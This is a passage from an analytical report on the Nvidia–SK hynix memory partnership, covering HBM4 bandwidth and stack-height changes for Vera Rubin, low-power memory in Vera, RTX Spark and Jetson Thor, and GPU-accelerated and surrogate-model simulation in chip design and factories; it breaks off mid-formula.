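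Nvidia gave no reason for the change in either document. In *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, Amir (2026) described it as a quiet edit. A footnote in the June datasheet marks the figures as preliminary, "up to and subject to change."

이 interprets the cut as a decision to secure steady early supply and better yield instead of creating a bottleneck by insisting on top speed. This makes sense because stacks from the same production line vary. The makers don't publish the real numbers, but suppose that 60 of every 100 stacks run reliably at 10.7 Gb/s and 80 at 9.4. The lower target would then give Nvidia a third more usable stacks from the same wafers. It would help most with whichever supplier found the higher speed hardest to reach, and a supplier that could reach it would lose some of its advantage.

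Memory supply probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Nvidia also cut the bandwidth of NVLink, its own connection between GPUs, by 17 percent, and NVLink doesn't depend on the memory makers. Power limits or signal quality could have affected both memory and NVLink bandwidth, but Nvidia hasn't published enough to establish the cause.

The changes to the HGX Rubin NVL8, a smaller server with eight GPUs, are larger and harder to interpret. Its memory bandwidth fell by 26 percent, and its memory capacity fell from 288 GB to about 250 GB per GPU. Both figures would roughly match either seven 36 GB stacks per GPU running at about 9 Gb/s, or eight slower stacks with slightly less capacity each.

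The cut to the Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth proportionally lowers the maximum speed at which it can generate an answer. If the processor has to read 100 GB of weights for each token, the maximum falls from 220 tokens a second to 192. Arithmetic speed did not change, so work that depends on it, such as reading a long prompt, should not slow much. Nvidia also kept its main performance claims. In both the June datasheet and the current page, it claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, on the same test model. Either the original claim was conservative, memory bandwidth does not limit that test, or Nvidia has not updated the comparison.

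### Shorter stacks

In June, The Next Web reported that Nvidia had asked for 16-high stacks as early as late 2026. But in late August, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, reported that Nvidia had asked Samsung and SK hynix to make 8-high stacks a larger share of the HBM4 they supplied for Vera Rubin. The aim was more flexibility over heat, packaging yield and scarce memory. DoNews' *英伟达调整HBM4供应策略* (2026) traces the story to a ZDNet Korea article published a day before Wang's, on August 26, which cited unnamed sources.

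The split between 8-high and 12-high stacks is unclear. 진 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 루빈 HBM4, 12단이 대세* that the research firm Counterpoint expected 12-high stacks to make up most of the HBM4 in Vera Rubin. Later in October, 장 (2026) reported in *삼성·SK, 내년 2월 HBM4 8단 양산 출하...엔비디아향 공급* that SK hynix and Samsung would begin volume shipments of 8-high HBM4 for Nvidia in 2027. The headline gives February as the start, while the summary gives the second quarter. Both forecasts could be right if the 8-high stacks arrive late and in modest numbers.

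Nvidia's published figures for the NVL72 still require 12-high stacks. With 3 GB dies, an 8-high stack holds 24 GB, so a GPU with eight stacks would have 192 GB instead of 288 GB. If Nvidia does put 8-high HBM4 into Vera Rubin, it will need to sell a version with less memory or use denser dies.

SK hynix addressed the reports on its October 28 call. It referred only to "some customers", although 董 notes a rumor that the customer was Nvidia. SK hynix called the move a sign that demand exceeds supply. It said customers want to build more accelerators (AI processors) from a limited amount of HBM, and lower stacks give them more stacks for the same total capacity. It added that denser dies make up for much of the capacity lost when a customer goes from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E.

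The first part of this reply is simple arithmetic. Eight 12-high stacks contain 96 DRAM dies, and the same 96 dies make twelve 8-high stacks:

| Stack | Capacity per stack | Stacks from 96 dies | Memory per GPU with eight stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-high HBM4, 3 GB dies | 36 GB | 8 | 288 GB |
| 8-high HBM4, 3 GB dies | 24 GB | 12 | 192 GB |
| 8-high HBM4E, 4 GB dies (assumed) | 32 GB | 12 | 256 GB |

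The DRAM dies that would supply two GPUs with 12-high stacks can supply three with 8-high stacks. The shorter stacks also have better yield, which raises the gain slightly above 50 percent. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, 96 dies make about 7.1 working 12-high stacks or 11.1 working 8-high stacks, an increase of 56 percent.

The second part depends on the size of the HBM4E die, which SK hynix did not give in its reply. With 4 GB dies, an 8-high stack would hold 11 percent less than today's 12-high stack, so "much of the lost capacity" would be a fair description. Some indirect evidence supports 4 GB. *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia has tested samples of Rubin Ultra, the next version of the GPU, with 192 GB and 256 GB. If those samples have eight stacks each, the capacities match the last two rows of the table. But 4 GB dies would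 save no silicon if each took up a third more of the wafer than a 3 GB die, because SK hynix would then get no more memory from each wafer than before.

SK hynix's second argument, about denser dies, also applies to HBM4E, the next generation, while most of the reports, including those by Wang and 장, are about 8-high HBM4 for Vera Rubin. An early news report of the call, 권 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"*, described the change as one from 12-high to 8-high HBM4, but a fuller article an hour later, 권 and 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, gives 8-high HBM4E, as does 董. For Vera Rubin, an 8-high stack with the same 3 GB dies has a full third less capacity than a 12-high stack.

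Less capacity doesn't necessarily mean less output, because the number of layers has little effect on bandwidth. A stack has the same 2,048 pins whether it is eight or twelve dies high. Wallstreetcn's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水，SemiAnalysis：瓶颈在于每单位带宽成本，而非每单位容量成本* reports that SemiAnalysis makes this argument about Rubin Ultra. SemiAnalysis argues that the cost of bandwidth limits AI models in use, and that 8-high stacks provide bandwidth with about a third fewer DRAM dies than 12-high stacks.

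For a model with 100 GB of weights and users whose caches take 2 GB each, a GPU with 288 GB has room for 94 users. At 19.2 TB/s it needs 15 milliseconds to read everything, so it produces at most about 6,270 tokens a second. A GPU with 192 GB and the same bandwidth has room for only 46 users but needs only 10 milliseconds, so it produces at most 4,600. Two of the larger GPUs together produce about 12,530 tokens a second, while three of the smaller ones, built from the same number of DRAM dies, produce 13,800, only 10 percent more. The gain is small because each GPU keeps its own copy of the weights. If the GPUs in each group shared one copy, as GPUs in a rack can, both groups would serve the same number of users and the three smaller GPUs would produce up to 50 percent more.

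Nvidia gains either way, because it can sell three GPUs where it would otherwise have sold two. Its customers get faster answers, but they also have to buy and power the third GPU. For SK hynix, the change costs little as long as it can sell all the DRAM it makes. It needs 50% more base dies for the same amount of DRAM, and more stacking work, but it told investors that it had already planned for both. SK hynix would be worse off if HBM stopped being scarce, because Nvidia would no longer build extra GPUs just because each one needed less memory, and SK hynix would sell a third less DRAM with every GPU that used 8-high HBM4.

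### SK hynix's production by October

SK hynix also said on the call that HBM4 yield was above plan and that it had raised its target, 권 and 박 report. It was shipping 12-high HBM4 on the schedule agreed with major customers, and it expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter.

"Above plan" is hard to evaluate because SK hynix gave neither the original yield target nor the new one, and a company can exceed a cautious target while still discarding many stacks. SK hynix also had a reason to sound confident, because the investment bank Bernstein had just estimated that Samsung had overtaken it in HBM revenue. The fourth-quarter forecast is more useful evidence, because investors can check it within months and SK hynix could hardly make such a forecast if the yield were very poor.

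SK hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said on the call that the company had agreed on 2027 HBM volumes and prices with major customers (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). He did not name the customers, but Nvidia, as the largest HBM buyer, is almost certainly one. SK hynix and Nvidia's June announcement left out both volumes and prices. If Nvidia settled its 2027 terms in these talks, the June agreement had not fully fixed them.

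### HBM4E and custom base dies

SK hynix finished delivering HBM4E samples in the second quarter of 2026, around the time it announced the partnership. If HBM4E takes as long as HBM4 did to go from first samples to volume production, it will enter volume production in the second half of 2027. 권 expects Rubin Ultra in the same period, so there would be little time to recover from a failed test.

Nvidia seems to be preparing for a delay. Until the middle of 2026, it planned to use 12-high HBM4E in Rubin Ultra. Since then, according to TrendForce's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*, it has also been evaluating 8-high HBM4E and both 8-high and 12-high HBM4, and had not decided when TrendForce wrote. TrendForce attributes the reevaluation to tight DRAM supply in 2027 and doubts about how quickly 12-high HBM4E will pass its tests and reach a good yield.

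Speed depends more on the HBM generation than on the number of layers in a stack. TrendForce expects 14 to 16 Gb/s per pin from HBM4E, compared with 11 to 12 from an improved HBM4. With a 2,048-bit interface, that is 3.6 to 4.1 TB/s per stack for HBM4E and 2.8 to 3.1 TB/s for the improved HBM4. TrendForce says Nvidia's main goal for Rubin Ultra is higher speed, followed by selling more GPUs. Given those priorities, Nvidia would rather use fewer layers than go back to HBM4, provided HBM4E is ready.

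Rubin Ultra is also a better test of the partnership than Vera Rubin, because some of Rubin Ultra's design was still undecided in June. 권, reporting on the larger July plan, writes that Nvidia and SK hynix will codevelop HBM4 and HBM4E in several configurations. This could mean real design work on the different versions, or it could mean that SK hynix makes a few standard parts and Nvidia picks one.

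A custom base die would be stronger evidence of joint design. Foundries now make this die like a logic chip, so a customer could put its own circuits into it, such as some that manage memory traffic, and free up space on its processor. The stack would then suit that customer's products and be hard to sell to anyone else. SK hynix said in October that it was working closely with major customers on custom HBM, but it did not name a customer, a product or a date.

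Plans for taller stacks continue despite the move to 8-high. 海豚研究 expects 16 layers in some HBM4 and HBM4E parts and 20 in HBM5. The present height limit would leave about 37 micrometers for each of the 20 layers and the base die. SK hynix would therefore need much thinner dies, a different bonding method, or a higher limit, which it would have to agree on with Nvidia and other processor makers.

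## Low-power memory for processors, PCs and robots

The June agreement also covers the Vera CPU, PCs built around the RTX Spark chip and the Jetson Thor robot computer. All three use LPDDR5X, a recent version of low-power DRAM. Nvidia publishes the capacities and bandwidths for Vera and Jetson Thor, and its RTX Spark page gives the capacity but not the bandwidth. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote* (2026) puts that at 300 GB/s. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth, with a Rubin GPU for comparison:

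| | Memory | Largest capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera CPU | LPDDR5X on SOCAMM modules | 1.5 TB | 1,200 GB/s | 1.25 s |
| RTX Spark | LPDDR5X | 128 GB | 300 GB/s | 0.43 s |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | LPDDR5X | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 0.47 s |
| Jetson Thor T4000 | LPDDR5X | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 0.23 s |
| Rubin GPU | HBM4 | 288 GB | 19,200 GB/s | 0.015 s |

### Why these products do not use HBM

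According to Wccftech's *RTX Spark*, the LPDDR5X memory in RTX Spark runs at up to 9.4 Gb/s on each of 256 data connections, which gives 256 × 9.4 / 8 = 301 GB/s. Each pin of the HBM4 beside a Rubin GPU runs at the same speed, but Rubin has 64 times the bandwidth because its eight stacks have 16,384 pins in total. That many connections need an interposer, while an ordinary circuit board has room for 256.

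Power is another obstacle to using HBM4 in PCs and robots. Holding at least 128 GB would take four 36 GB stacks, and at the 40 watts per stack that Ma and Patterson estimated, the stacks would draw 160 watts. Nvidia rates the RTX Spark chip in a laptop at 45 to 80 watts. The Jetson T5000 draws 40 to 130 watts, and in Nvidia's reference design for a humanoid robot it runs on a battery of about 1 kWh that lasts around three hours, StorageReview reports. The robot, including its motors, therefore uses about 330 watts on average.

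Capacity is the obstacle to using HBM4 in Vera. Matching the processor's 1.5 TB of memory would take 42 stacks, more than five times as many as a Rubin GPU has, and they would draw nearly 1.7 kilowatts.

### The Vera CPU and its SOCAMM modules

Nvidia designed Grace, Vera's predecessor, to work alongside its GPUs by moving data to and from DRAM and preparing it before and after the GPUs' calculations. Vera does the same for Rubin, with more than twice Grace's memory bandwidth (xpu.pub, 2026). Vera is also Nvidia's first standalone server processor, according to Techzine, and competes with Intel's Xeon, AMD's Epyc and Amazon's Graviton.

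Nvidia is selling the standalone version mainly for AI agents. When a model learns to write software, for example, GPUs generate the code and CPUs compile, run and test it in isolated environments called sandboxes. Thousands of sandboxes run at once, often with one core (an independent processing unit) for each. If a test finishes too late to influence the next step of training, the GPU's work on that code is wasted. Vera has 88 cores, so each gets about 17 GB of memory when the full 1.5 TB is installed, and nearly 14 GB/s of bandwidth.

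Most server CPUs use DDR5 instead. xpu.pub points out that Vera has twice the memory bandwidth of AMD's top Epyc, which has twelve channels of DDR5. Nvidia says its memory also uses less than half the power of traditional DDR. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that comparison, but Ma and Patterson's figures also suggest a power saving.

LPDDR has traditionally been hard to replace. Its signals are weak and travel reliably only over short distances, so manufacturers usually solder the chips to the board close to the processor. The server's owner then can't add memory later, and may have to replace the whole board if a chip fails. A small outline compression-attached memory module (SOCAMM) is a small board of LPDDR chips with flat contacts. Screws press these against matching contacts on the server's board, which keeps the connection short. NVIDIA's *Vera CPU* describes the modules as detachable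 and replaceable in the field.

Nvidia writes that SOCAMM brings low-power memory into the data center "for the first time". This can only refer to replaceable memory, because Grace already used LPDDR5X in servers.

The module also changes how Nvidia can buy memory. A manufacturer that solders memory needs the right chips when it builds the board, but with SOCAMM it can build the board first, then fit whichever size is available from any maker whose modules have passed the tests. This should help Nvidia in a shortage, but it probably weakens SK hynix's bargaining position, since switching to another maker's modules is much easier than replacing HBM inside a finished package.

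SK hynix could still sell a great deal of this memory. Nvidia lists a rack of 256 Vera CPUs with up to 400 TB of it, while an NVL72 rack has about 21 TB of HBM4. Even if each gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as low-power DRAM, a Vera rack with the maximum memory needs about six times as much wafer capacity as the HBM4 in an NVL72. Many buyers may install less, and Nvidia has not said how many Vera racks it expects to sell. But for a memory maker with limited factory space, supplying Vera could be a large commitment.

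### What it means to share memory

In a typical gaming PC, the CPU and GPU have separate memories. The GPU can read its own memory quickly, but the computer has to copy data into it first over a slower connection. A model that does not fit in the GPU's memory runs slowly or not at all, even if the CPU's memory has plenty of free space.

RTX Spark's CPU and GPU share a single pool of memory. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) describes the chip as two smaller chips joined by a 600 GB/s link, one containing the GPU and the other the CPU and input/output circuits. Both use the same memory addresses, so the GPU can read a model the CPU has loaded without needing a second copy. Android Authority's *NVIDIA RTX Spark explained* notes that phones have worked this way for years. The memory bandwidth is 300 GB/s, half the speed of the link between the two chips.

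Sharing memory also has drawbacks. The CPU and GPU compete for the same 300 GB/s, though the CPU usually needs less of it. Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* found that the CPU cannot use the full memory bandwidth on GB10, the closely related chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark mini-PC. The GPU cannot use all the memory capacity, because Windows and other programs need some. In a footnote to *Surface Laptop Ultra*, Microsoft warns buyers of its 128 GB RTX Spark laptop about this limit but gives no figure. Wccftech puts the GPU's maximum at 111 GB.

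Jetson Thor's CPU and GPU also share one pool of memory. Both need the continuous stream of data from a robot's cameras and sensors while the robot is moving, and sharing memory saves the time and power of copying it.

In Nvidia's larger machines, "shared" has a looser meaning. Pi3g's *Nvidia GB300 Specifications (including memory bandwidth and LLM benchmarks)* lists 748 GB of "coherent" memory in a desktop computer from the generation before Vera Rubin, meaning that the CPU and GPU always read the same up-to-date data. This memory consists of 252 GB of HBM3E at 7.1 TB/s and 496 GB of much slower LPDDR5X. Vera Rubin likewise links the CPU's LPDDR5X to the GPU's HBM4. The GPU can use the CPU's memory for data it needs less often, such as the KV caches of users who have paused, but reading the weights from there would make text generation much slower.

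### How large a model fits

At 4 bits per weight, each weight takes half a byte, so 111 GB could hold a model of 222 billion weights, with no memory left for the conversation. A model of 200 billion weights would take 100 GB and leave 11 GB for the KV cache and other working data. Jetson Thor's T5000 has the same total capacity and should hold a model of about the same size, depending on how much memory the robot's other software uses.

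Speed is more of a problem. If the processor reads every weight for each token, a 100 GB model cannot exceed 300 / 100 = 3 tokens a second on RTX Spark, which is slower than most people read. The ceiling is much higher for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*, but uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion weights for each token, or 2.5 GB at 4 bits. These are the ceilings for a single answer, ignoring the KV cache:

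| Model at 4 bits per weight | Memory for weights | Read per token | RTX Spark | Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights, all used | 15 GB | 15 GB | 20 tokens/s | 18 tokens/s |
| 120 billion, all used | 60 GB | 60 GB | 5 tokens/s | 4.6 tokens/s |
| 120 billion, 5 billion used | 60 GB | 2.5 GB | 120 tokens/s | 109 tokens/s |
| 200 billion, all used | 100 GB | 100 GB | 3 tokens/s | 2.7 tokens/s |

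Actual speeds are lower, because the processor also has to read the cache and cannot always use the memory's full bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts models suit these machines unusually well, since they need a lot of memory capacity but relatively little bandwidth. Microsoft advertises its laptop for models of up to 120 billion weights. A model of that size is practical at a conversational speed only if it uses a small part of its weights at a time.

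The RTX 5070, a desktop graphics card, has less memory than RTX Spark but more bandwidth. Tom's Hardware lists it with 12 GB of memory at 672 GB/s, so it can read a small model more than twice as fast as RTX Spark can. But at 4 bits per weight, it can't hold a model with more than about 24 billion weights.

A robot usually has a stricter time limit than a chatbot. If the robot must choose a movement ten times a second, and each choice takes one pass through the weights, Jetson Thor can read at most 27 GB per choice. That limits the model to about 55 billion weights, even though the memory could hold several times as many. For a robot that has to react quickly, extra bandwidth would therefore be more useful than extra capacity.

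### Codevelopment or standard parts?

Huang confirmed that Vera uses SK hynix's DRAM, which establishes that Nvidia is buying the memory, but he did not say that SK hynix had helped design it or what share of Vera's memory the company would supply. In their joint release, the companies named no low-power part or design task.

The case for joint design is weaker for low-power memory than for HBM4. JEDEC's LPDDR5X standard sets the commands, voltages and timing that let a processor work with any maker's chips, and Samsung and Micron also make LPDDR5X. HBM4 follows a JEDEC standard too, but low-power DRAM has no base die to match to Nvidia's processor, and its maker can test most of it without that processor.

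By June, Vera Rubin was in full production and Jetson Thor had been on sale since 2025. RTX Spark was new to Windows PCs, but Timm, in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, traces its design to the GB10, which went on sale in DGX Spark in 2025. Nvidia had therefore already settled the memory systems of all three products when it announced the partnership. It developed RTX Spark with the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek, which designed the half of the chip with the CPU and input/output circuits. Any serious redesign of the memory connection would probably need MediaTek's engineers too, but the June release does not mention the company.

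Micron, a competitor of SK hynix, said in March 2025 that it had developed its SOCAMM in collaboration with Nvidia. JEDEC has since worked on an open standard for the second version, SOCAMM2, which would make it easier for several companies to supply interchangeable modules. In January 2026, months before the partnership, SK hynix said it would expand its AI memory range to include SOCAMM2, which its rivals were also making.

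The two companies can still do useful work on standard parts by testing chips at the top of the speed range, reducing power use, and deciding which capacities SK hynix should make in volume. Nvidia would need some of this from every supplier, much as it does with HBM. Closer joint design, where engineers change the memory and the processor to suit each other, is more plausible for future products. HotHardware reports that Nvidia plans new PC chips for 2028 and 2030, so engineers could still influence their memory. But the partnership's minimum term could end in June 2028, so much of that work may depend on an extension.

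For the current products, the agreement's supply clause probably matters more than codevelopment. HotHardware called it a "horrible time" to enter the PC market because of the memory shortage. Nvidia has added a 64 GB version of DGX Spark to the original 128 GB one, a change ComputerBase attributed to the price of memory. The smaller version has too little memory to run a 120-billion-weight model comfortably at 4 bits per weight, so the shortage is already limiting what buyers can do with these machines. If SK hynix reserved enough ordinary LPDDR5X for Nvidia, that would help more in the near term than a new kind of memory in 2028.

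## Nvidia software in SK hynix's chip design and factories

In the software part of the June agreement, Nvidia sells to SK hynix. Nvidia is short of memory, so the main question is whether this work will increase the supply.

### What the simulations calculate

Technology computer-aided design (TCAD) simulates how chips are made and how their transistors behave. NVIDIA's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations*, a December 2025 post about SK hynix's work, describes two stages. Process TCAD models manufacturing steps such as etching, which removes unwanted material, and predicts the resulting shape. Device TCAD then calculates how that shape behaves electrically, so engineers can reject a bad design without making a wafer.

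A TCAD device simulator divides a transistor into a mesh of tiny tetrahedra. It must find the voltage and the state of the charge carriers at every corner, and because each value depends on the values around it, it must solve for all of them together. *Mesh-Native Physics-Informed Graph Surrogates for TCAD-in-the-Loop Design Space Exploration* (Popryho, Sadeghi and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) uses meshes with up to tens of thousands of corners and three unknowns at each. The simulator solves each mesh at nine combinations of voltages. The paper puts the time for one design at minutes to hours. According to Nvidia, the longest TCAD simulations take several weeks.

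The number of runs is often a bigger problem than the length of each one. Junghan Kim, who leads SK hynix's TCAD intelligence team, described an etching process with at least five steps and more than ten inputs per step, including pressure, temperature and gas flow. Testing every combination of two settings for 50 inputs would take 2^50 runs, about a million billion.

A lithography machine uses light and a patterned mask to print circuits on a wafer, but the light bends and blurs such tiny features. Computational lithography software calculates this distortion in advance and changes the mask so that the pattern prints correctly. Changing one shape also affects the light around its neighbors, so the software has to repeatedly adjust the mask and recalculate across the whole die. The newest masks use curved shapes and require trillions of operations, as 이 (2026) explained in *엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대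 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*. Nvidia (2025), announcing a similar collaboration with Samsung, called computational lithography the most computationally intensive work in chip manufacturing.

### Running the same calculation on GPUs

One way to save time is to keep the same equations but move the calculation from CPUs to GPUs, which can do far more arithmetic at once. Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries include ready-made GPU code for common steps, such as solving large sets of linked equations. This is the safer of the two methods because the results should be almost the same as those from CPUs.

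SK hynix reported its clearest result at an Nvidia event in Seoul on November 9, 2026, where Kim said his team could analyze heat and deformation across a whole chip more than 30 times as fast as on CPUs. The team reused calculations from small areas of the chip and split the rest among several GPUs. The speed increased almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

The 30-fold speedup was relative to a CPU system running 32 threads (parallel streams of work), according to *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* (박, 2026). That is a modest baseline, since a single server CPU can have more than 50 cores. If the old code ran one thread per core and scaled perfectly to 52 cores, the advantage would fall to about 18-fold. SK hynix would still save a lot of time, but without the number and model of GPUs, we can't tell how much of the gain came from using more hardware.

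Other companies have reported speed-ups of a similar size. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, cut one materials simulation from five days on 64 CPU cores to about two hours on one Nvidia B200 GPU, which Nvidia counts as a 55-fold speed-up. In lithography, Nvidia and Siemens reported a speed-up of up to 12-fold in October 2026, and Nvidia and Samsung reported 20-fold a year earlier. SK hynix said in June 2026 that it was also using CUDA-X for lithography, but it has not published a speed-up. Nvidia's October 2025 announcement with SK Group had not mentioned this use.

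### Training a network to approximate the simulation

The other method replaces some runs of the simulator with a surrogate, a neural network trained to predict the simulator's results. SK hynix builds its surrogates with Nvidia's PhysicsNeMo. A surrogate can be thousands of times as fast as the simulator, but it adds its own errors to the simulator's.

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed AI Accelerated Retention Analysis of Ferroelectric Vertical NAND*, give an unusually complete example. The researchers, from Georgia Tech, Samsung and Nvidia, wanted to predict how quickly a new type of flash memory cell loses its data. (Flash, unlike DRAM, keeps data when the power is off.) They worked as follows:

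1. **Data.** They ran a conventional TCAD simulator for five thicknesses of one layer, four temperatures and six lengths of time, which makes 120 combinations. For each one, the simulator produced maps of voltage, charge and current inside the cell, and a curve of how current changes with voltage.
2. **Training.** They adjusted the network to reduce *data error + λ × physics error*. The data error is the difference from the simulator's results. The physics error grows when a prediction breaks the equation linking charge to voltage, or when stored charge increases over time instead of leaking away. The number λ sets how much the physics counts.
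3. **Prediction.** Given a thickness, temperature and time, the network predicts the maps, and a second network uses them to predict the current curve. This takes about 0.1 seconds on a GPU, compared with 30 minutes for the simulator on a 52-core CPU.
4. **Checking.** They compared the predictions with the simulator's results. The maps differed by about 0.1 percent, and the physics term had reduced the overall error by more than 40 percent compared with training on data alone.

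The prediction is 18,000 times as fast, but this figure leaves out the time needed to produce the training data. The 120 simulator runs took 60 hours, so a team that needed only those 120 answers would gain nothing from a surrogate. For 10,000 answers, the simulator would take 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months, while the surrogate would take the initial 60 hours, some time for training and about 17 minutes for the predictions.

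Jeong and colleagues found a close match for the voltage at which the cell switches on, but this result comes from the same 120 cases they used for training. Their example of an unseen temperature, 350 kelvin, is only 8 degrees from one in the training data. They also compared the network with the simulator, not with real cells, so the network would reproduce any mistake the simulator makes.

### SK hynix's etching model

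SK hynix's own surrogate predicts how a shape changes during etching. It represents the shape as a mesh of points connected to their neighbors, predicts how each point moves over a short interval, and repeats from the new shape. This approach needs relatively little training data because similar local rules apply across the surface, but small errors can build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. In the December 2025 post, Nvidia reported that accuracy improved when the mesh was rebuilt at every interval and when the material information was updated, but it did not publish the size of either improvement.

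In November 2026, SK hynix said the model was tens of times as fast as its existing simulation. A year earlier, Nvidia's Tim Costa had claimed that AI sped up SK hynix's TCAD by "up to" 360 times, according to Asia Business Daily. Costa may have meant a different simulation or the best result from many tests. SK hynix's lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because it is more recent and comes from the company that runs the simulations.

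Samsung reported much larger speedups at the same Seoul event. It cut a heat and mechanical analysis from about 18 hours to 41 seconds, roughly 1,600-fold, and 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속*, reported gains of between 1,000-fold and nearly 4,000-fold. Much of the difference from SK hynix's 30-fold speedup is probably due to the method. Samsung trained a neural network to predict temperature and deformation in small regions and then joined the results, whereas SK hynix spread the calculation itself over GPUs.

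| Calculation | Method | Speed-up | Compared with | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, heat and deformation of a whole chip | GPUs | More than 30× | 32 CPU threads | None |
| SK hynix, etching | Surrogate | Tens of times | Existing simulation, hardware not given | None |
| SK hynix, TCAD (Nvidia's 2025 figure) | Surrogate | Up to 360× | Not given | None |
| Samsung, heat and deformation | Surrogate on GPUs | 1,000–4,000× | Multicore CPU, about a day | None |
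| Jeong and colleagues, flash memory cell | Surrogate | 18,000× | 52-core CPU, 30 minutes | About 0.1% on the maps |
| Applied Materials, materials simulation | GPUs | About 55× | 64 CPU cores, five days | None |

For SK hynix, the missing error figures matter more than the exact speed-up. Kim said that each new product brings new equipment and materials, which leaves little time to make a model accurate, and that experimental data is scarce early in development. His team trains a surrogate on a small amount of data and then uses it to generate more. The generated data lets engineers explore more settings but adds no new measurements, so if the surrogate is wrong about how a new gas etches a material, the generated data will be wrong too.

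Engineers can reduce this risk by going back to the slow simulator. Popryho and colleagues trained several networks and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. They started with 147 simulated designs, then ran the full simulator on 53 more, chosen largely for that uncertainty. *Surrogate-Assisted Compact-Model Extraction for SKY130 CMOS at 77 K* (2026) warns that a surrogate can put close candidates in the wrong order, and its method reruns the leading ones in the real simulator. With the timings from the flash memory example, screening 10,000 designs would take 17 minutes and rerunning the best 20 would take ten hours, compared with seven months to simulate all 10,000.

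### The October 2025 agreement

SK Group had already arranged to buy much of the computing power for this work. On October 31, 2025, Nvidia and SK Group announced an AI factory with more than 50,000 Nvidia GPUs for SK hynix, SK Telecom and the group's other companies. SK Group also planned to rent capacity to outside organizations. It expected to finish the factory's first phase by late 2027, so SK hynix probably used other machines to get its 2026 results.

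SK Telecom planned a smaller system as well, starting with more than 2,000 GPUs, to run SK hynix's factory models and AI agents for more than 40,000 employees. (The very large data center that SK Telecom announced in June 2026 is a separate project.)

### The factory digital twin

A digital twin of a chip factory starts with a 3D model of the building and its machines. Engineers combine data from many design programs using OpenUSD, an open format for 3D scenes. Nvidia's Omniverse libraries then display and simulate the scene, so engineers can see, for example, whether moving a machine would block an aisle.

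SK Telecom is building the twin for its sister company, SK hynix. It completed a proof of concept in 2025 and announced on June 1, 2026, a week before the partnership, that it had applied the technology to SK hynix's factories. It planned to introduce the commercial version in phases. SK Telecom has also worked on making the very large scenes load quickly and has developed AI agents that convert factory data into a usable form.

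Once the model contains the aisles and machines, software can use it to plan routes for mobile robots. This is hard to calculate because one robot with 15 deliveries could make them in about 1.3 trillion different orders. Nvidia's cuOpt searches for a good plan within limits such as each robot's capacity, and engineers can test the plan in the digital twin. According to Nvidia, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn already connects its twins to its material control systems and uses cuOpt to optimize the flow of robots and parts. For SK hynix, the two partners wrote only that digital twins "can" support this kind of work.

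SK hynix aims to build an autonomous factory by 2030. Chip factories are already highly automated, but much of that automation follows fixed rules, and engineers make the difficult decisions. Do Seung-yong, SK hynix's head of digital transformation, said at Nvidia's developer conference in March 2026 that neither human experience nor fixed rules could keep up with the growing complexity, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*. He said AI had already cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half, and he expected robots to reduce parts inventory by about 30 percent.

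| Work at SK hynix | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Heat and deformation analysis on GPUs | Working in research |
| Surrogate for etching | Working in research |
| Lithography calculations with CUDA-X | In use, no results published |
| AI for maintenance and defect analysis | In use |
| Synopsys simulation software on Nvidia GPUs | In testing in October 2025 |
| Factory digital twin | Applied to factories, commercial rollout in phases |
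| Robot routing with cuOpt | Described as possible |
| AI agents connected to the twin and older factory software | Under exploration in June 2026 |
| AI that helps researchers build simulation models | Planned |
| Autonomous factory | Planned for 2030 |

At a conference in November, Nvidia showed a scene from the SK project in which AI agents analyzed the causes of faults in a virtual factory, as 권 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 "韓, 피지컬 AI 핵심 역할"…SK·현대차·두산·LG와 AI 팩토리 협력*. This suggests progress on the agents but does not establish that they are running in a working plant.

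### Will it produce more memory?

SK hynix presents the autonomous factory as a way to boost production capacity, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030* (2026). Better software could help engineers reject more bad designs before making trial wafers, find good manufacturing settings sooner, and diagnose faults faster. A digital twin could also reveal layout mistakes before workers install the equipment, which is useful when a company is expanding quickly.

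But faster software does little to shorten the longest delays, which come from building new factories and getting their machines delivered. Trial wafers still have to go through the plant, and Nvidia still has to test the finished stacks. SK hynix is itself spending heavily on physical tests. *Trinity Fab* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company plans to open a $654 million line in May 2027 where Korean suppliers can try their products on production-grade equipment.

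Even in development, the speed-up applies only to the time that engineers spend waiting for simulations. If a project takes T months, simulation accounts for a fraction f of that, and software makes it s times as fast, the new length is

T × (1 − f + f / s)

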